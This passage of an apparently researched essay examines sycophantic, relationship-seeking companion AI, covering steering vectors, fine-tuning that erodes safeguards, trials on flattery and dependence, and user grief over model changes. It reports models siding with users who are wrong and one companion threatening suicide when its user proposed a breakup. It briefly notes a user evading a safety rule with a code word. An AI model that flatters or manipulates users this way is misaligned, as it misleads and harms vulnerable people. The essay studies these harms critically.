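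The effect on other abilities is mostly unknown. With the sceptic and judge vectors, the models still got all 16 target facts right, but that is a very small test, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* lists general ability as untested. The right vector strength also varied by task, so an owner would have to experiment.

A more likely side effect is coldness. Flattering replies tend to be friendly as well as wrong, so subtracting the difference can remove some of the friendliness too. Prompts can have a similar effect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, on 390 scenarios that invite flattery and 110 in which some validation is the right response. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed between 26 and 64 per cent of the first kind, and seven of the eight failed at most 5.5 per cent of the second. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first made every model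 less sycophantic. But in a smaller test of four assistants, a short accuracy prompt made three of them withhold deserved support more often, and two still did worse when the prompt also explicitly allowed warmth. A lonely person might reasonably stop using a robot that had become accurate but cold.

An advantage of steering a derivative model is that nobody has to trace which models it came from. If the man in Belgium wanted his mother's adoring robot to agree with her less, he could compute a steering vector from the fine-tune it runs, without help from Google or the hobbyist who made the fine-tune. A toymaker that rents a hosted model normally can't do this, because it only exchanges text with the model and has no access to the activations. But the vector isn't stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the model file from his computer gets the adoring version unless he also passes on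 the vector and the instructions for using it.

### Do safeguards in the weights last?

Further training can remove safeguards a developer has built into a model, and the thousands of files 10a Labs counted show that people do this on purpose. Most owners of companion robots are not trying to remove safeguards, so accidental loss matters more here.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can easily undo a developer's work to make a model less toxic. The effect was hard to predict, and it appeared in popular community models that had been fine-tuned for unrelated purposes, such as better support for other languages.

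In the control that Shi and colleagues ran with untouched replies, two of the three models lost a third or more of their already low resistance to flattery, though nobody had trained them to flatter. Of 900 questions, Qwen gave about 58 non-flattering answers before the neutral fine-tuning and 37 afterwards, and DeepSeek went from about 39 to 19. Llama rose slightly, from 33 to 38. These counts are small, so they give only a rough idea of the effect, and the exact sizes of the changes mean little.

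Fine-tuning can also weaken one safeguard while leaving others intact. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals but were less resistant to users' false beliefs. A hub or toymaker that tested only for refusals would have judged these models safe.

### Dangerous knowledge and flattery

Casper and colleagues found that filtering the training data gives lasting protection against dangerous knowledge but not against tendencies such as toxicity. Flattery is probably like toxicity here, because it doesn't depend on knowing particular facts.

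Fine-tuning a model to flatter its users takes far less training than teaching it a subject it has never read about, such as virology. To teach it virology, someone has to find the material and train the model on it at some length. A model that doesn't flatter its users can still write a fawning courtier into a story, so fine-tuning only has to change when it flatters. In the warmth experiment, two passes through 3,667 replies were enough to shift five models.

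A correction for flattery, on the other hand, is good enough if it usually survives changes made by hobbyists who aren't trying to remove it. If it survives in 700 of 1,000 derivatives, the owners of those 700 robots are better off, and the other 300 robots do them no harm. A safeguard against weapons has to meet a higher standard, because it may have failed if one determined expert gets past it, even if it keeps out a thousand other people.

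No one seems to have tested this directly, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could take a model that flatters in 60 per cent of test conversations and a corrected version that flatters in 30 per cent, and apply the same popular companion fine-tune to both. If they ended up at 70 and 50 per cent, 20 of the 30 points of improvement would have survived, and developers would have a good reason to correct their models before release even though others will fine-tune them for companions. If both ended up at 70 per cent, the developer's correction would not help companion owners, and the correction would have to be made later in the chain.

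### Correcting the last version in the chain

Whoever trains a model last has the most influence over how it behaves. A hobbyist making a companion could, without anyone's permission, mix examples of kind disagreement into the training set. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this helps a little. If hubs showed sycophancy scores, they would need to test each derivative instead of reusing its parent model's score.

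Software around the model can also correct some harmful behaviour. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends checks that run outside the weights. One such check could catch a goodbye that uses guilt, or a claim that the companion will suffer if the user leaves, before the user hears it. It would work whether the robot ran Google's original model or a fortieth-generation fine-tune, as long as the owner left it switched on.

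## How much harm is at stake and what a body adds

Correcting a flattering robot takes effort from developers, device makers or owners, which is only worthwhile if the flattery does real harm. Most of the evidence comes from people typing or talking to chatbots. Trials with talking robots are fewer and smaller, and most are about other questions.

The amount of harm also depends on what the robot is compared with. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely widower could be better off with a flattering robot than with no robot, and still worse off than with one that sometimes disagreed with him. The second comparison matters more here, because a correction leaves the robot in his home and changes only how it behaves.

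### One flattering conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, seven of them open-weight, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

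The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People who got the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of those who received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

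Participants preferred the model that had this effect on them. After the live conversation, they rated the flattering model's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The paper's title calls this "dependence", but wanting to use a model again after one conversation is much milder than finding a companion hard to give up.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism.

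In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply to it. A warm, human-like style changed their judgement no more than a machine-like one, and telling them that a person had written the reply made no difference either. A robot's body may therefore not add much to the effect of a flattering answer. But flattery worked better on participants who thought the adviser was objective, so a body could matter if it made the robot seem more or less impartial.

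### Three weeks of flattery

Two of the same researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, then worked with others on a longer trial that included a neutral version, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 text conversations over three weeks about situations in which they were doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The researchers made the neutral version by removing approving language from its replies in a second step.

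People who talked to the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. The difference is small, a fifth of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the flattering chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. So the woman who has stopped answering her sister's calls might see her friends as often as before but enjoy their company slightly less.

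Participants who used the flattering chatbot still preferred advice from friends and family over the chatbot's, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. This seems to be because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

The trial found no significant effect on two main outcomes: how well participants felt other people understood them, and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. The chatbot also carried nothing over between conversations, whereas a companion robot may keep notes for months.

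In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Users would probably choose similarly if a robot's settings page offered "honest" and "supportive" characters.

### Companions that seek a relationship

Besides the harm from flattery, a companion can foster dependence by acting as though it wants a friendship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They used steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for closeness. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten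 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Measure | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

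Participants grew sadder about the conversations ending even as they enjoyed them less. In the first session they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. About 23 per cent of all participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

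These people were not clinically addicted, and some of the sadness may have been ordinary politeness or regret that a study was over. When the month ended, 44 per cent of participants took extra time to say goodbye to their AI. That is a better test than a questionnaire because they had to give up some time to do it, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the others.

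Attachment peaked at the half-strength setting, and full strength put people off. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, saw a similar reaction among 22 adults who used a companion chatbot for a month, some of whom felt "pushed" when it kept asking about their feelings. A crude, clingy fine-tune might therefore be less dangerous than a moderately friendly one, and a correction that only tones down an overbearing companion could make its owner more attached to it.

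Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at a strength of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral. An owner who downloads an ordinary assistant and never fine-tunes it may already have a companion that encourages some attachment.

The month of conversations did not measurably change participants' emotional or social health, whichever version they used. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Harm could still develop over a longer period, or in people who talk far more. Participants talked for roughly 100 to 200 minutes in total. The average for Reachy Mini is about 100 minutes a month, so the trial is a reasonable guide to typical owners but not to those who talk to the robot all evening.

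### Does a voice make dependence worse?

A companion robot speaks, whereas participants in the flattery trials read text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared voice with text. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked.

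After controlling for time spent, people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. On a scale from 1 to 5, the regression estimates for dependence were 0.07 lower for the neutral voice and 0.11 lower for the expressive one. This is mildly reassuring for talking robots, since many people would expect a human-sounding voice to increase dependence.

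However, people who used the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who used text. The analysis holds time constant, so it leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking longer. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice had more problematic use and less contact with other people than heavy users of text.

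The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after allowing for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more.

Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole group, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the fall. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, states that participants received $100 for finishing. This gave them a reason to keep talking that most owners lack.

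### Evidence of benefit

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each day's conversation with a chatbot than before it. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. On the second day, when the gap fell just short of significance, average loneliness was 32.9 after the conversation and 37.1 in the control group. This is a small improvement, and the researchers measured it right after each conversation.

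Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month and produced no lasting gain. The two studies are compatible if companions give temporary relief. Even temporary relief is worth something to a person who spends every evening alone, and that is a good reason not to take companions away.

It is a weaker reason to leave companions flattering. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions benefited people's health no more than the cold ones over the month. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between people who used flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots. On average, owners would probably lose little if a correction made their companion somewhat less agreeable, although some would miss the old manner.

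### Teenagers

The trials above recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about the minors whom California's new laws protect. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media that 52 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

Evidence from 2026 on what happens to teenagers who use AI companions is mostly descriptive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* is a study of 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from people aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort, a chance to explore their identity and practice for difficult conversations. They also described emotional dependence, neglected schoolwork and companions that had replaced friends. Many knew the companion was artificial and felt guilt or grief anyway.

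The researchers searched 895,600 posts for words about attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts they selected contain a lot of all three. They used a language model to guess the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of exams. The study can help decide what a trial with teenagers should measure, but it can't show how common these problems are or whether the companions caused them.

### What a body might add

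Unlike a chatbot, a robot is physically in the room, moves, can turn to face people, and usually has a regular place in the home. Its owner may also be able to touch it. Each of these features could affect dependence differently.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) reviews research on relationships with robots. Older work attributes the advantage of physical robots to their presence in the room rather than to their having a body. Even that advantage is not reliable. In one experiment, a physical body made an agent feel more socially present when people could touch it, but had no effect or a negative effect when they could not.

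Touching a robot may calm people even if they have no relationship with it. Khan and Blagrove describe a study by Imamura and colleagues in which cortisol, a stress hormone, fell after contact with a robot in both owners and non-owners. They predict that a robot nobody can touch would steady a person's body in the same ways as a chatbot, such as by reducing stress, and that only a robot offering responsive touch would do so in new ways. If so, a plush toy such as Fuzozo could add more than a desktop robot such as Reachy Mini. Nobody has tested this prediction. Khan and Blagrove also expect a robot's presence to strengthen some effects that don't involve touch.

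A robot that droops when its owner says goodbye might make her feel responsible for it. Knox and colleagues list a tendency to arouse protectiveness among the potentially harmful traits of companions, but they offer it as a hypothesis. Researchers may also mistake a shared rhythm of movement between a person and a robot for a bond, when the person may only be adjusting to a robot that moves on a fixed schedule.

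**A robot's fixed place** could reduce or increase the harm. A desktop robot stays at home when its owner goes to work, while her phone goes with her. But a robot on the kitchen table is there every time she makes tea, and she doesn't have to open an app to be reminded of it.

### A robot compared with a chatbot

Kidd and Breazeal found in 2004 that people were more engaged with a robot than with an animated character on a screen. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot with a chatbot, both using GPT-3.5. The study gave 26 university students daily therapy exercises to do at home for two weeks. Fourteen used Blossom, a small crocheted robot that moved its head and read the model's messages aloud, and the other 12 used the chatbot.

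The researchers measured the share of each student's replies that revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions. With the robot, this share rose from 27 per cent on the first day to 42 per cent on the last. With the chatbot, it fell from 20 to 12 per cent. Active engagement also rose with the robot, from 84 to 90 per cent, and fell with the chatbot, from 79 to 69 per cent.

The groups were very small, and the researchers had excluded students with more serious symptoms of depression. The robot also had a voice, and the paper doesn't describe one for the chatbot, so the body may not explain the whole result. But Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed less to a voice than to text, which makes it less likely that the voice alone explains it.

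Kian and colleagues measured disclosure and engagement, which are desirable in therapy. They did not measure whether the students became attached to the robot or found it hard to give up. Disclosure still matters for flattery, because a person who shares more opinions with a robot gives it more to agree with, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

None of the trials described here varied both the robot's body and its flattery, which a study would have to do to show whether a body makes flattery worse. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) comes closer by considering a robot body together with an empathetic tone, but it examines how much empathy people show. An empathetic tone also differs from flattery, since a robot can sound empathetic while telling someone that she is wrong.

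### What long home studies show

People can like a robot, obey it or talk to it for months without being attached to it. To separate these, Khan and Blagrove ask four questions:

1. Does the tie last, and does it matter to the person emotionally?
2. Does the person prefer this particular robot to an equivalent one?
3. Does the robot's presence change the person's body, for example by reducing stress?
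4. Does the person turn to the robot for comfort when upset, and explore more confidently when it is near?

They reserve the word "attachment" for cases where the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are yes. Many published claims fall far short of that standard. One study reported "bonding" after 16 people had listened to a robot give two speeches of less than three minutes each.

Studies of robots in homes offer better evidence, but each of them answers only part of the question.

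| What researchers observed | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 19 families still had their reading robot four years after a six-month trial | A lasting tie | Whether anyone would be distressed without it |
| Owners of Aibo, a robot dog, paid to have their own unit repaired instead of accepting a working replacement | Preference for one particular robot | Whether it reduced stress or gave comfort |
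| Children touched a robot more during a separation episode at home | Seeking comfort when upset | Whether any other robot would have done as well |

Zhao and McEwen studied the 19 families and called their tie to the robot "emotional attachment". Since the children had outgrown the robot's purpose, keeping it looks more like keeping an old teddy bear than like dependence. The Aibo owners' refusal of a working substitute is stronger evidence of a personal bond. Khan and Blagrove found no study showing both a preference for one particular robot and an effect of that robot on its owner's body.

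Proof that people become attached to robots would also not show that the attachment harms them. Khan and Blagrove accept that depending on a robot can be harmless and that competent adults may choose it. For example, a man who is fond of his robot and sees his friends every week does not need a correction.

### Older people

Older people are an obvious market for companion robots, but there is little evidence about this age group, and most of it concerns robots that don't converse. Khan and Blagrove discuss a study by Wada and Shibata in which care-home residents shared two robots and the researchers tested the residents' urine for signs of stress. Because the residents shared the robots, the study can't show whether anyone was attached to a particular one. A larger dementia-care trial by Moyle and colleagues included an inanimate version of the robot as a control. Such a control is the right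 way to find out what the robot adds to a soft toy, but the trial recorded behaviour and did not test for a bond.

In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent at the end. But the average participant was 40, and the researchers did not design the trial to study age.

Khan and Blagrove also worry about care homes, where residents may have little say in whether the home brings in or removes a robot. A manager could use evidence that residents have bonded with robots to justify employing fewer staff. The harm would then come mainly from the staff shortage, and correcting the robot's flattery would not fix that.

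### A trial that would settle it

A better trial would vary the model's behaviour and its body separately. Two groups would get a desktop robot, and two would get a tablet with the same voice, memory and model, kept in one place at home. For each device, one group would have a flattering model and the other a corrected one. A fifth group would have no companion, to show whether either kind is better than nothing.

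| | Flattering model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tablet with a voice** | 400 people | 400 people |
| **Desktop robot with the same voice** | 400 people | 400 people |
| **No companion** | 400 people in total | |

The groups need to be this large because the effects in earlier trials were small. Suppose flattery lowers satisfaction with other people by 0.2 standard deviations on a tablet and by 0.4 in a robot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that extra 0.2, researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four main groups. About 400 would be enough if they also surveyed everyone at the start and those scores correlated at 0.7 with the final ones. The 800 robots would cost around $319,000 at Reachy Mini's lowest price. If the body added only 0.1, the trial would need four times as many people.

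Open-weight models suit such a trial because no company could change them halfway through. The groups given a flattering companion could use a model as its developer released it, so nobody would receive a worse companion than people already download. A smaller study could later add a plush robot to test the effect of touch.

The trial should last at least six months, with a follow-up after a year, because novelty wears off and participants' feelings were still changing in the fourth week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Researchers would measure loneliness, emotional dependence, time spent with other people and satisfaction with that time. They should also record what people do, such as whether they make up after a real quarrel. Near the end, they could offer each participant an identical robot with no memory of them, to see whether they preferred the old one. A short planned break from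 the companion would show how hard it was to give up.

Khan and Blagrove point out that people who agree to such a break on the first day don't yet know how attached they will be, so researchers should ask for their consent again before it starts. They also argue against staging separations for children or care-home residents, and would study these groups only during interruptions that happen anyway.

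Even a trial of this size would miss rare disasters. If flattery contributed to a suicide or a psychotic episode in one user out of 10,000, the 1,600 people with a companion would probably include no such case. Evidence about harms that rare has to come from doctors, families, courts and the companies that receive complaints.

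## Whether changing a companion causes harm of its own

People who rely on a companion may suffer when somebody changes it, even if the new version is better for them, and that harm counts against the correction. The evidence comes from large, mostly sudden changes that companies made to hosted companions. No one seems to have studied a change that removed only flattery.

### Replika loses its erotic role-play

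On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

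In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in early 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor an update alone explains the reaction.

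Posts mentioning mental-health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63 (0.13 to 0.65 per cent of posts). The software's labels were only roughly accurate. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classified as sad, 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

None of this shows how many users were distressed. Only 3,784 people wrote the posts, and the researchers put Replika's active users at 2.5 million. Some users who didn't post were surely upset, and some who did mainly wanted a refund, which 321 posts after the change mentioned. The data also don't show how long the distress lasted. They end less than four weeks after the change, and posts were more negative than before on nearly every day until then.

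### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models let people adjust their tone and warmth.

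A tenth of a per cent of the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025 would still be 500,000 people. The share must have been higher among paying customers, since OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears. But OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model, so keeping it might have been dangerous too.

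Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement and then gradually declined. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of the results. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent cited users' rights, and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings.

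Huiqian Lai's study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found a similar mixture after the August removal. Of nearly 1,500 posts, 22 per cent described the model as a companion, according to the Free Press Journal. The study also quotes people who had built their work around GPT-4o or resented losing the choice. Some of the protest was therefore ordinary customer complaint, which is a weaker reason than grief to leave a flattering model alone.

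### Two updates compared

De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika change with the launch of GPT-5. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each event. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent for Replika and 15 per cent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautioned that these are measures of language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit posters are likely to be heavy users.

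GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, so its launch is the closest example here of a correction for flattery. But it was also colder, and OpenAI replaced the whole model at once, so users' reaction can't show how much they minded losing the flattery alone.

### How attached users respond

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners. The forum's mood had been slowly improving before GPT-5 arrived, then worsened slowly, without a sharp drop. Some members may have stayed unhappy for months, though unhappy newcomers joining the forum could produce the same pattern.

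Participants generally blamed the company and saw the companion as its victim, describing it as "censored" or "lobotomized". The changes rarely ended a relationship. People repeated familiar phrases to bring back the old character, and one used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering a safety rule. Others copied their companion's instructions and memories to another company's model. Lee and colleagues therefore question whether restricting companionship is the best way to protect these users.

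Not everyone disliked the new model. One person was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", and three described being "called out" by a companion as a milestone in the relationship. These accounts come from only a handful of volunteers, but they suggest that some people attached to a companion would accept one that disagrees with them.

### China's deletions in July 2026

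*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 凤凰网, 2026) reports that at least two large platforms removed user-created companions on the day China's rules on companions took effect. One woman was telling hers that she would soon be home for dinner when the app displayed a notice of the companion's deletion. A month later, she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and did not notice.

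ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes another woman who cried for days. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), some users describe an "emotional void". The rules do not forbid adults to have companions, so the platforms seem to have gone further than the rules required. Making the companions less flattering might have been enough to comply, and might have prevented much of this grief.

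### Loss or withdrawal?

A user's grief over a changed companion doesn't show that the companion was bad for her. It may have given her real comfort until a company took it away. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se", and that the risk is that a company's actions can hurt the person who is attached. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, De Freitas thinks people may become anxiously attached when a companion turns inconsistent. An abrupt update may therefore cause unhealthy attachment itself, in which case users' distress is weak evidence of how dependent they were before the update.

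On the other hand, the distress a change causes may not be a reason to avoid it, just as feeling terrible after quitting is not a reason for a heavy drinker to keep drinking. Someone who can't cope when a program becomes less agreeable may already have depended on it too much. No companion lasts forever, so delaying a change could make the eventual loss worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model attuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the people most harmed by a companion's fault may also be the most opposed to correcting it.

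Both accounts could be true of the same person, and counting sad posts can't distinguish between them. A company could learn much more by surveying its users before announcing a correction, then giving the new version to a random half in January and the rest in July. Suppose the January group is sadder in February. If by June they are less lonely and see more of their friends than the people still waiting, the distress was temporary and came from giving up something harmful. If they are still worse off than the waiting group in June, the change did lasting damage.

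It would also help to know who suffers most. If it is mainly people who had already tried and failed to cut down their use, that would suggest dependence. People with busy social lives who were just as upset would more likely have lost something they valued without being dependent on it.

### Small changes and lost personalities

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which companion users imagined an update. In one, 320 people imagined either that their companion was unchanged or that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. In the imagined scenario, only some could return to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn the original companion, on a 100-point scale.

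| Imagined update | Cannot go back | Can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

In another experiment, 302 people imagined technical improvements to a companion. Mourning averaged 14 for an unchanged companion, 21 for one that understood language better, and 40 for one that could now be in love with hundreds of other users at the same time. People therefore seem to react less to how much a company changes a companion than to how the change affects their relationship with it.

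A careful correction for sycophancy could leave most of the relationship unchanged. When the woman who has stopped answering her sister's calls complains about her sister again, the robot could keep its usual voice and jokes, sympathise, and then suggest calling her. If it refused to discuss her family at all, she might feel as rejected as Replika's users did. The milder correction should hurt much less, but nobody has tested this. Corrections can also make a model colder, so a developer should test for that before sending one out. The reaction to ChatGPT's April 2025 rollback is a poor guide to how companion users would respond, because ChatGPT's users had known the flattering version for only a few days.

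### Ways to soften a correction

Companies should warn people before a big change, but there is little evidence that notice reduces grief. Users of the companion app Soulmate knew that it would close and could say goodbye, yet the researcher Jaime Banks told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief". The protest over GPT-4o peaked despite two weeks' notice, which the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called inadequate. A proper test would compare people who were warned with people who faced the same change without warning.

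No one seems to have tested gradual change either. A host that used steering could gradually strengthen the correction over ten weeks. This might give people time to adjust, but they would also get flattering advice for longer. If the host kept the change secret, it would be using the kind of outside control that Lange objects to.

**Keeping a companion's memories** matters to many users, some of whom have exported chat logs of more than a million characters. But a companion that remembers everything may still seem like a stranger if its personality changes. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people found changes in someone's morality or personality more disruptive than changes in memory. Keeping old memories can also preserve the fault that the change was meant to correct.

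**A choice of versions** is the only one of these measures with experimental support. When a companion had changed, the option to return to the earlier version reduced imagined mourning from 51 to 39, still far above the 16 for an unchanged companion with the same option. The option also increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

An option to go back could prolong the distress, and going back also restores the flattery. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts and found that people who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion. One described being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

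OpenAI's tone controls are a compromise that lets users keep a friendly manner while the developer makes the model less ready to agree. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth itself reduces accuracy. Users also need the replacement to last. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company had used feedback about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after retiring GPT-4o.

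Some people would do better with help leaving their companion than with a corrected one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who chose to end the relationship reached closure more easily, although people who are ready to leave might cope better anyway. They designed a cloud-shaped companion that suggests ending the relationship once the user has made progress with real people, but they have not tested it.

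In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and reports that one companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Removing such threats would be a good first correction, since it would make leaving easier and few users would miss them.

### When only the owner can change the robot

An owner who runs a model on her own computer can refuse every change, so no company can impose one on her as Luka did on Replika's users, but the flattery may continue. She can make a correction less painful than a company could, because she chooses the date and can keep the old model. She could try a better model for a month before deciding whether to keep it, although she could always switch back to the old one with a short command.

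Harsh corrections to hosted companions may drive people towards local ones. After the Chinese deletions, some users loaded their chat logs into programs on their own computers, and one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had moved a companion to a local model. Others were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it was retired (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In Wu's data, only 976 of the 27,560 posts that made a demand (3.5 per cent) asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through open weights. But people willing to set up their own companions are probably among the most attached, and no company could correct those companions afterwards.

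A local model also protects only the person who controls it. If the man in Belgium replaces his mother's adoring model overnight, she may feel the same loss that Replika's users felt. He should tell her beforehand, keep the robot's voice and its harmless memories, and make sure she has a person to talk to that week.
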